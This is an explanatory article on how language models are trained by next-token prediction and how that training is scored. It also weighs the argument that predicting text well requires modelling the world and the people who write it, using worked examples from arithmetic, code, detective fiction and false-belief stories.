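# Why Predicting Text Requires Modelling the World and the People Who Write

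## Language models, next-token prediction and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and their developers first train them on this task, using trillions of words from books, websites, code and conversation. According to a well-known argument, a network could not do the task well without some model of the world that the text describes and of the people who wrote it. The strength of that argument depends partly on what "well" means, and here the word has an exact meaning from information theory.

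Text prediction predates the neural networks now used for it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, supplying the right letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, and missed most often at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the most continuations are possible. In the 1970s, speech-recognition researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon applied the idea with n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the previous one or two. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* says the method was limited because the number of parameters grows exponentially with the length of the context, and because counts for one phrase don't help with a similar phrase. Neural networks got around both problems, and since 2017 most large models have shared one network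 design, the transformer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek remark in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2026) that developers now train these models essentially to get better at Shannon's game.

### Tokens and probabilities

Most language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. A tokenizer, a separate program that developers fix before training, cuts the text into these tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes, merging the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeating this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and Scheibner and colleagues measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on English web text.

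The network computes a raw score for each of these tokens. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again.

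A model that predicts only the next token is also a model of entire documents, because its predictions determine the probability of any text. The probability of a text is that of its first token, multiplied by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on.

### Loss, and how training lowers it

During training the network runs over text that somebody has already written, so the right answer at each position is simply the token the author used. The cost of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is the average cost over the T tokens of a text:

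loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A correct token that had probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 6.64 bits, so a model that gave these probabilities to two tokens in a row would have an average loss of 3.82 bits per token. A model that gave both tokens 0.1 would have a lower loss, 3.32 bits per token. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the loss is infinite if the correct token had probability zero. A good predictor therefore has to spread its probability over everything that might happen, in the right proportions.

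Training then changes the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Suppose the next token in the example was "all". Calculus shows that the score for "all" should rise in proportion to 0.56, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, while the scores for "the", "your" and "that" should fall in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A procedure called backpropagation traces these changes back through the network to adjust every parameter slightly. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, the objective acts directly only on the token that came next; the others lose probability because the total must stay at 1. The network then moves on to the next position, with the real text as its context regardless of what it predicted.

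The training signal is only which token came next. It does not indicate whether a sentence is true or specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* emphasizes the second point with an analogy to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, even though people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. The analogy is enough to show that a network trained to predict words need not contain only word statistics, but experiments are needed to establish what it does contain.

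Those experiments, and any fair measurement of loss, must use text from outside the training data. A model can lower its loss on training text by memorising particular passages, so a low loss there is little evidence of how well it predicts other text.

### Bits, nats, perplexity and bits per character

Papers report the loss in different units. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or *e* to the power of the loss in nats. As Lascarides explains in *FNLP lecture 6*, a loss of 6 bits is a perplexity of 64, which is usually read as the same uncertainty as a choice among 64 equally likely options.

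*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large open model had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 short stories from Reddit. The paper puts English at roughly 3 to 4 characters per token.

| Measure | From 2.56 nats per token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | divide by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2 | 3.69 |
| Perplexity | raise *e* to the power 2.56 | 12.9 |
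| Bits per character | divide 3.69 by 4, or by 3 | 0.92 to 1.23 |

The last row is there because tokenizers differ. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so per-token figures from two models may not be comparable. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) reports that a new way of building tokens cut perplexity on test text by 12.3%, from 323.71 to 283.85, but improved bits per character by only 0.9%, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from the change of unit.

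Many recent papers divide by bytes instead of characters, which gives almost the same result for plain English but not for other scripts. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes. Neither division completely removes the tokenizer's influence, because the tokenizer also affects how many bits the model needs to encode a given text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) makes this point against several papers that call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". Small differences between models with different tokenizers are therefore somewhat suspect.

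### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Lascarides asks students whether a loss of 5.2 bits is good. There is no way to tell from that number alone, because a low loss may mean a good model or an easy text. Information theory makes this distinction precise.

*N-gram Language Models* uses a horse-racing example. Someone bets on one of eight horses in each race, choosing the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, the fourth with 1/16 and each of the last four with 1/64. Even a predictor with these exact probabilities cannot predict each choice with certainty. Its average loss is 2 bits per race, which is the entropy of the bets. A predictor that treats all eight horses as equally likely has an average loss of 3 bits, one bit more because its distribution is wrong.

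The same split holds for any model. Write P for the true distribution and Q for the model's. The expected loss is the average of −log Q(x) over outcomes *x* drawn from P, and −log Q(x) equals −log P(x) plus log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Taking the average of each term gives

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P), the entropy, is the average of −log P(x), and KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [P(x)/Q(x)]. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Entropy does not depend on the model, so training cannot touch it. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, state the identity for language models and draw the consequence that parameters minimise the loss exactly when they minimise the divergence. The best possible predictor is the true distribution itself.

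The "true distribution" of text, P, is shorthand for the probabilities that follow from the data-generating process, which includes the events, what the writer knew and wanted, the editing, and the decision to publish. It is an idealisation, because most passages of more than a few dozen words occur only once, so nobody can find P by counting, and the probability of a given word changes with the date and with much earlier parts of the text.

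On real text, we can measure only the sum of the entropy and the divergence. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character could be close to the lowest possible loss or well above it, and we need a separate estimate of the entropy of English to tell which. The divergence is also an average, weighted by how often each context occurs. If following the plot of a novel saved 5 bits on one token in ten thousand, it would lower the loss by 0.0005 bits per token. A model can therefore have a divergence very close to zero and still be badly wrong in rare situations.

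### Prediction as compression

Shannon noticed that the record of his guessing game, which has a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each miss, contains all the information in the passage. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could use the record to restore the passage. A better guesser produces more dashes, which makes the record simpler.

In modern versions, a second copy of the model takes the place of the twin, and a method called arithmetic coding produces the record. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" probability 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model gives "I" probability 0.6, so the encoder keeps the matching 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to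 0.36. It continues through the rest of the string, then writes down a short binary number inside the final interval. The decoder runs the same model, finds which letter's interval contains the number at each step, and so recovers the letters one by one.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the token probabilities, so identifying it takes about as many bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of that product. This logarithm is the sum of the individual tokens' losses, and the overhead is at most 2 bits for the whole text. The compressed length in bits is therefore almost equal to the total loss.

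Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress data. It shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or 0.66 bits per byte, while the common program gzip reached 32.3%. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, though, so some of that advantage may be memorisation. Decompressing the file also requires the model, and if its parameters are counted, the compressed version is 140 times larger than the original. More surprisingly, Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, while the image format PNG reached 58.5%. Because Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it had to pick up the patterns in each patch while compressing it.

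Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file barely lengthens the compressed version, the compressor in effect gives that letter a high probability. This is true even of gzip, which works largely by finding repeated strings and which nobody credits with a model of the world. So the slogan that prediction is compression, and compression is understanding, needs a further step. Simple methods can achieve some compression, and the argument has to be about what further compression requires.

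### Pretraining and post-training

All of this describes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. It produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions of the same kind, because in some documents, such as exam papers, a question is followed by more questions.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first continue training with the same loss as before, but on instructions paired with good responses. They then use pairs of preferred and rejected responses to make the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which the model writes whole solutions and training raises the probability of those that pass the check. At that point the objective is no longer to predict existing text, because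 there is no author's next token to match.

Olmo 3, an open family of models, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on another 100 billion from a smaller, selected mix. The reasoning version then learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models, and from about 200,000 preference pairs, before a final round of reinforcement learning.

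The systems that people use in 2026 have had both pretraining and post-training, so their behaviour is hard to use as evidence about what prediction alone teaches. When an assistant explains a joke or proves a theorem, the ability may come from pretraining, another model's worked solutions, reinforcement learning, or a mixture. Failures are also hard to trace to one kind of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and finds that post-training changes how models read out what they represent, so an assistant's wrong answer does not necessarily mean that its base model lacked the information.

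Better evidence comes from base models and from small networks that researchers train from scratch only on prediction. For a few open model families, researchers can also track how an ability changes during training, because the developers have released a copy of the model after each training stage. Olmo 3 includes a series of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first training on worked solutions.

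## The argument that good prediction requires modelling the world

The argument rests on the predictions that simple methods like gzip's get wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, likes to use the example of a detective novel. The next word to predict is the culprit's name, which the detective is about to reveal on the last page. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever said that a system that guesses such words very well must have understood something significant about the novel.

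Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Events in the world and the thoughts of writers cause text to be as it is.
2. These causes leave regularities in the text.
3. Some of the regularities are predictable only by something that tracks the causes, which means keeping an estimate of them and updating it as the text goes on.
4. Training rewards every improvement in prediction, including improvements that come from tracking causes.
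5. Language models have the size, the data and the learning method to find those improvements.

Therefore, trained models come to model the world and the people who write about it.

Hardly anyone disputes that text has causes and that they leave traces. The traces may be unusually easy to find in text. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild points out in *Language and Thought* (2024) that all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than 30 seconds of very low-quality video. Language records mostly the facts people care about, and Rothschild argues that this makes it feasible to learn general inference from text. The disputes are about the other three premises.

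### Who has made the argument

Sutskever made the claim about causes explicit in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described text as "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", which gets more detailed as the network's predictions improve. He counted people as part of that process. The same month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that next-token prediction is enough to deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

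On Clearer Thinking, he presented this as an "intuitive argument", not a proof, and said that understanding is a nebulous concept while accuracy at guessing the next word is easy to measure. In a talk that Stanford eCorner published as *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he also assumed that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones. If so, a network that predicts words very accurately may work much as people do when they speak. This assumption is about how networks work inside and does not follow from anything about prediction.

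The writer Gwern Branwen named the argument the "pretraining thesis" in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's GPT-3 model. People constantly produce text that depends on logic, causality and history without spelling them out. A model first learns the easy patterns, such as letter frequencies, spelling and which words go together. After that, it can reduce its loss further only by learning harder ones. Branwen concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", and argues that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

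Branwen then gives reasons for doubting the thesis, which is "logically impeccable" but had always felt "too much like a magic trick". Prediction could have been like other methods in computer science that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe to run. There might not be enough text in existence for subtle things like logical reasoning to stand out from the noise. The networks might be far too small, or their design might be incapable of abstraction. Or they might only ever learn surface patterns and isolated facts.

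These doubts are all about premise 5, and an experiment settled them for Branwen. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and its loss fell with model size about as forecast. GPT-3 was a base model, so post-training can't explain the result.

More recent versions of the argument use examples in which predicting a text is harder than writing it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. Anything that could predict a novel answer would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter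 AGI Friday in mid-2026, takes an example from the same two writers in which doctors keep case histories of a disease that nobody understands. A doctor needs no theory of the disease to record that a patient with a cough later developed a fever, but a predictor has to get the fever right before seeing it reported. If this is correct, the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text does not limit what a predictor could learn from it.

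Researchers tend to state the claim more cautiously. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), next-token prediction on sufficiently diverse data "may implicitly learn" models of actions and their effects, and training directly on records of actions and outcomes can improve those models.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the inference altogether. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that people have a model of the world, and that copying what they say is not the same as having one. This is an objection to premise 3, because it implies that the cause worth tracking is the writer and not the world. The case histories are a difficulty for this objection, because what the doctor writes next depends on what happened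 to the patient, so a predictor of the doctor's words has to predict the illness too. Sutton's distinction has more force where writers are mistaken or leave things out.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People use the argument to support at least three conclusions, which differ in how much they need.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect predictor must behave as if it had a model of the world and of writers | 1 to 3 | The model need only cover differences that show up in text |
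| Training pushes networks towards such a model | 1 to 4 | The push may be too weak, or easier patterns may come first |
| Trained networks contain such a model | 1 to 5 | A network may make the same predictions in another way |

Even the full set of premises does not quite establish the claim most people care about, which is the one about what networks contain. If a network has found every available improvement, it predicts as well as something with a model of the world, but concluding that it uses a similar mechanism requires a further premise.

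### What a perfect predictor has to track

For simple sources of text, mathematicians know exactly what perfect prediction requires. Suppose a machine prints one word a day in a log. It prints "error" on 10% of days if it works properly and on 60% if it has a fault. If the log so far implies a 0.2 chance of a fault, the probability that the next word is "error" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. If "error" appears, the chance of a fault rises to 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, and the probability of another "error" the next day rises to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. To get these numbers right, a predictor has to respond to the log exactly as if it were keeping track of a fault that the log never mentions.

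The log is a simple example of a hidden Markov model, a process with unseen states that may change over time and that determine the probability of each word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) sets out the general result that the best possible prediction requires only the probability of each hidden state given the text so far and the next-token probabilities for each hidden state. Researchers call the first of these the belief state.

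A related result covers processes whose hidden states nobody knows. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. These groups, which Crutchfield and Young introduced in 1989 as "causal states", are the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields arrived at the same object independently. A perfect predictor must distinguish pasts from different groups but need not distinguish pasts within a group. If two faults in the machine always led to the same log, a perfect predictor could ignore the difference between them. Premise 3 therefore holds for an ideal predictor, but only for the parts of the world that affect the text.

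The words "as if" also matter, because a table could make the same predictions as a careful engineer even though no entry in it stood for a fault. When the machine's condition never changes, the right probability depends only on how many times each word has appeared in the log, so the table would only need to list that probability for every pair of counts.

Such a table could in principle replace any predictor of texts up to a fixed length, but it would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different passages of just 20 tokens. The argument therefore holds only for networks that are large enough to contain a model of the world but too small to predict well without one. *The Scaling Hypothesis* applies this reasoning to arithmetic. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, so memorising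 is more compact at first. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and at some point the simplest way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic.

### A theorem about networks of limited size

No real network predicts perfectly. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a result for networks that predict only as well as their size allows. They ask whether a network that learns only to predict one token at a time will also get longer passages right.

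They measure this with tests called distinguishers. A test receives the real beginning of a document and the next *k* tokens, which come from either the document or the network, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a calculation is wrong. The test's advantage is the gap between its average output on the network's continuations and on real ones. If it outputs 1 for 5% of the network's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.04.

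The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. The tests are also recurrent networks, with chosen limits on their size and running time. For a chosen window of *k* tokens and tolerance ε, the training procedure picks a network size at random from a suitable range and minimises the next-token loss at that size and the next one up. With probability at least 0.9, it produces a network against which no test within the limits has an advantage greater than ε. If the tests have at most ℓ units, the network needs on the order of k²(k + ℓ)/ε⁴ units, regardless of document length.

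The proof uses any successful test to lower the loss. If a test has advantage α, the correction goes through the text in blocks of *k* tokens, multiplies the probability of every continuation on which the test outputs 1 by *e* to the power −α, and rescales the probabilities so they total 1 again. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token, and that a slightly larger network can carry it out.

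So if a test can catch the best network of one size with an advantage above ε, the best network of the next size up must have a loss lower by more than ε²/4k. For a window of k = 10 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, that is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss can't keep falling by that much at every step, because it can't go below zero. For most sizes, then, the best network passes every test, without anyone having to know what the tests were.

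This supports premise 4 well. Any flaw that a limited test can detect within *k* tokens raises the network's loss, and a somewhat larger network could remove the flaw. If a small network can check the steps of a derivation, then minimising the loss is in principle enough to produce correct derivations up to *k* tokens long.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The network really has the lowest loss possible for its size. Ordinary training makes small adjustments to the parameters and may stop well short of that.
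- The loss is the average over the true distribution of documents. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents it would take to learn from a finite sample.
- The tests look only *k* tokens past a real beginning. They can catch a contradiction between the network's next few words and the real text before them, but not one between two passages that the network wrote further apart than that.
- The network may take as long as it needs for each token, and the bound on its running time grows exponentially with *k*.

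The time bound reflects a real difficulty, not just a weakness of the proof. For example, a program can easily write sentences that begin like "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a test can easily check the answers. A network that predicts from left to right receives the product first and has to factor it, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. The theorem guarantees that a network with a modest number of units can get the factors right, but for such numbers it would take too long to be of any use.

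### From a lower loss to what training finds

The factoring example also shows why the argument is weakest where it concludes that training will produce an ability because that ability would lower the loss. A network that could factor large numbers would have a lower loss on any text that lists their factors, but nobody expects training to produce such a network for that reason.

Most of what the argument requires is far easier than factoring, but the step can fail in other ways. Training follows the slope of the loss from wherever the network is. It may therefore have no route to an ability that helps only once many parts are in place, because no small change towards that ability need reduce the loss. The gain may also be tiny, as with following the plot of a novel, while learning the names of more towns or the layout of more websites could reduce the loss far more. Branwen writes that "neural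 nets are lazy", meaning that the parts of a network that memorise or use superficial features learn fastest, and more abstract parts overtake them only if the network and the data are large enough.

Sutskever has become more guarded about this step. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he added that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on that data, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and has every technique ready, but later does less well than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. So even if text carries a great deal of information about the world, there is room to doubt how much of it training extracts in a general form.

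Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that even the lowest possible loss does not fully determine what a model learns. They trained a small transformer on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings follow two rules: the numbers match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They then gave the network prompts that break the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still made the numbers match. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs.

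The researchers also trained two more versions, one with a helpful extra training signal and one with a misleading one. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal on odd prompts like "abaa". Such prompts never occur in the data, so the way a version handled them did not affect its loss. Whether a network learns "equal numbers" as a separate rule therefore depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data.

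Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version of this result for prompts that are possible but very rare, so the variety of real text may not rule out most bad solutions. For one standard theoretical model of text, they show that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still fail to learn a task from examples in its prompt when the prompt is long enough. Real language models do learn tasks this way, so something besides low loss must explain why.

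### The same predictions from different mechanisms

Networks with nearly the same output probabilities can have very dissimilar internal representations, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows how to construct such pairs. Cao and Vempala's theorem is also only about the text a network produces, so it doesn't establish how the network works inside. The network constructed in their proof tests every possible continuation of *k* tokens. If the test checks arithmetic, the network does contain something that checks arithmetic, but it gets its answers by exhaustive search, which is not what people usually mean by a model of the world. The theorem leaves open whether the networks that training produces are anything like this one.

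Some theorems about agents look stronger. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that can predict how its environment changes. The paper contrasts this with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. Under strong assumptions, that theorem shows only that a good controller always makes the same choice in the same situation, though people often cite it as proof that a good controller must be a model of the system it controls.

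Neither result carries over directly to a base model, which predicts text that already exists and has no goals to achieve in an environment. The newer theorem is also ultimately about behaviour. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that in proofs of this kind, an observer reconstructs the world model by giving the agent different tasks and seeing what it does.

There is a more specific reason for doubt about transformers. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its memory, which pushes it to form a summary like the belief state. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context and work out what it needs afresh each time. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that it therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World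 Models* (2025) adds this pressure with a second training objective, predicting the network's own next internal state as well as the next token. Transformers can also form such summaries without the second objective. *Beliefs in feedback* cites a 2024 experiment that found belief states inside a small transformer after ordinary next-token training.

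## What technical, fictional and conversational texts require a predictor to know

Premise 3, that a predictor must track a text's causes to predict some of its regularities, is easiest to judge on particular passages. Each passage in this section stops just before a word, and we compare a rule that uses only how common words are and which ones tend to occur together with a predictor that does better. If the rule gives the right word probability *p* and the better predictor gives it *q*, the better predictor needs log₂(*q*/*p*) fewer bits to encode the word. The probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

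### Technical text

Suppose a laboratory report contains the words "We tested 1,840 samples in March and 2,310 in April, a total of ..." The next word is 4,150, treated here as a single word although most tokenizers would split it. A predictor that relies on word frequencies can learn that a four-digit number is likely here, but frequencies give it no good basis for choosing among the 9,000 candidates. If it gives each the same probability, its loss on the correct number is 13.1 bits. A predictor that adds the two figures might give 4,150 a probability of 0.95, which reduces the loss by about 13 bits.

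The remaining 5% is there because a person wrote the report and might have rounded to 4,200, left out some spoiled samples or added wrongly. If the report then gives the percentage rise from March to April, it works out to 25.54%, but the next word could be "25.5", "26" or "about", depending on how this writer rounds.

The next passage is a short Python program followed by its output:

```
x = 3
for i in range(4):
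    x = 2*x - i
print(x)
```

The loop runs four times, with *i* going from 0 to 3, and *x* becomes 6, 11, 20 and finally 37. A frequency rule would favour small round numbers and numbers that already appear in the program, and might give 37 a probability of 0.005. A predictor that keeps track of *x* could give it 0.98 and save 7.6 bits. A predictor that runs *i* from 1 to 4 but otherwise follows the loop correctly gets 22 and saves no bits.

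The same program might appear in a forum post by a confused beginner. After "I expected this to print", 22 becomes a good prediction, because counting from 1 is a common mistake. After "but it printed", the answer is 37 again. To predict both numbers, a predictor has to work out what the program does and what the beginner thinks it does.

The physics professor in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It is a harder case of the same kind. Suppose the student asks which way a helium balloon moves inside a closed car when the driver brakes, and after a silence the professor replies, "It moves ..." The balloon moves backward, because the heavier air surges forward and pushes it back. A predictor that works this out might give "backward" a probability of 0.85. A frequency rule might give "backward" only 0.1 and "forward" 0.7, because passengers and loose objects lurch forward when a car brakes.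 The first predictor's loss on "backward" would then be 3.1 bits lower than the frequency rule's.

According to the supplement, predicting the answer involves predicting how the professor will understand the question, what she or he knows, and how that knowledge will be applied. The prediction depends as much on who is answering as on the physics. If another student were answering, "forward" might be the better prediction, although it is wrong. The transcript also leaves out whatever the professor thought during the silence, so a predictor has to make up for the missing steps.

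This example is weaker than it looks, because the balloon is a standard classroom puzzle and a network could have memorised the answer. The supplement's argument is about an answer that nobody has written down before. Even then, a predictor may partly succeed without knowing any physics. If it detected only that the question sounds like a trick, and gave "forward" and "backward" a probability of 0.5 each, it would save 2.3 of the 3.1 bits. The conclusion that a predictor must reason at least as well as the professor applies only if the predictor gets such answers right about as reliably as the professor.

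### The detective novel

Sutskever's example of the detective novel works in the same way. Suppose the suspects are a nephew, a doctor, a housekeeper and a secretary. The police arrest the nephew halfway through, so "nephew" often appears near words like "guilty". But two clues point to the doctor. He says he came on the 6:40 train, which takes 50 minutes, yet the gardener spoke to him at the house at 7:15. He also mentions a paper knife before anyone has told him how the victim died. At the end, the predictor has to complete the detective's sentence, "The murderer is the ..."

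A frequency rule might give "nephew" a probability of 0.55 and the other three 0.15 each, for a loss of 2.74 bits on "doctor". A predictor that ignores the clues but uses the genre convention that the first person arrested is innocent might give "nephew" 0.04 and the others 0.32 each, which reduces the loss to 1.64 bits. A predictor that follows the clues might give "doctor" 0.80, for a loss of 0.32 bits. Of the total reduction of 2.4 bits, 1.1 come from the convention rather than from working out who was where at 7:15.

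*Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) formally distinguishes a detective's reasoning from a reader's. A detective inside the story has only the clues. A reader also sees the order in which the characters appear and may know the author's other books, so the reader can sometimes guess the culprit even when the clues are insufficient. The paper's best possible reader considers every way the story could continue and, for each suspect, adds up the probabilities of the continuations in which that suspect is guilty. A perfect next-token predictor would have to do the equivalent, which is not quite the same as solving the crime. The paper's example is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Dickens left unfinished. A writer often has one ending planned, but the best reader can only spread probability over all the endings that fit the existing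 chapters.

How much the clues help a predictor depends on the book. Under detective fiction's "fair play" convention, a reader could in principle solve the mystery before the detective explains it. But if conclusive fingerprints turn up on the last page, unconnected to anything earlier, even perfect reasoning about the earlier clues saves no bits. Authors also differ in how much they mislead. Wagner and colleagues had a language model estimate who the culprit was while ignoring possible misdirection, and its estimates favoured the right person much earlier in eight Sherlock Holmes stories than in nine Hercule Poirot stories. A predictor that recognises Agatha Christie's style therefore has reason to give the obvious suspect a lower probability.

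Genre knowledge still can't replace the inference that the reader of a murder mystery has to make. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the author may not have made that inference. The author can choose the doctor first and then invent clues that fit, much as a program can choose prime factors first and then multiply them. The paper tests this idea on simple artificial data, where a model has to infer missing information to predict well. The models learned more structure when they had to make this inference, and in one experiment they learned a strategy that the process generating the data didn't use.

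The example is hard to test on real novels. In *WhoDunIt*, Gupta (2025) asked models to name the culprits in out-of-copyright mysteries, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 82.7% of the time. But the models had probably seen these stories in training, along with study guides that reveal the endings, and their accuracy dropped when Gupta swapped the characters' names. Gupta also doesn't say whether the text given to the models ended before the detective's explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models inferred anything from clues.

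### Conversation and false beliefs

Someone describing an evening at home might say, "Ann put her keys in a drawer and went out. While she was out, Ben moved them to a box. Ann came back for her keys and opened the ..." The best next word is "drawer", because Ann thinks her keys are still there. A predictor that relied on word association might choose "door", which often follows "opened the" and goes well with "keys". One that tracked only the objects' locations would favour "box".

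| Predictor | "door" | "box" | "drawer" | Cost of "drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses word association | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| Tracks the keys | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| Tracks Ann's beliefs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.32 bits |

Tracking beliefs saves 3 bits compared with word association. Tracking only the keys does somewhat worse than word association, because it puts most of the probability on the wrong word. So a network that had learned to follow objects but not beliefs would have a higher loss on this passage than one that had learned neither, although following objects would lower its loss on many other passages.

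One passage isn't enough to tell which method a predictor uses. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) has a similar story, in which James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise, and his wife moves them while he is gone. It adds three control versions, in which James is present for the move, someone tells him about it, or nobody moves the keys. Tracking only where the keys are gives the right answer in all three controls but fails in the original. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes another shortcut, presuming that the character will be mistaken, which works in the original but fails in the controls.

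Counting words can also mislead a predictor. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) used newly written passages of this kind, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. Each passage mentions both places twice, and the versions vary which place comes first and which comes last, so a predictor can't get every version right by counting mentions or choosing the latest one. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 fairly small open models on the same passages. The best scored 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people.

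If people complete such passages with the "wrong" place about one time in six, a perfect predictor of their completions should assign the right place a probability below 1.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models favoured the object's original location more after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". They suggest that "thinks" is a cue that the belief is false, and that a model could learn this association from word statistics. If so, a predictor can get some of the benefit of tracking beliefs from the verb alone.

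In most everyday text, people know where things like their keys are, so a predictor that tracks only where objects are would do about as well as one that also tracks what people believe. Tracking beliefs helps when somebody is mistaken, uninformed or lying, which is fairly common in jokes, gossip, court reports and fiction.

### Adding up hidden circumstances

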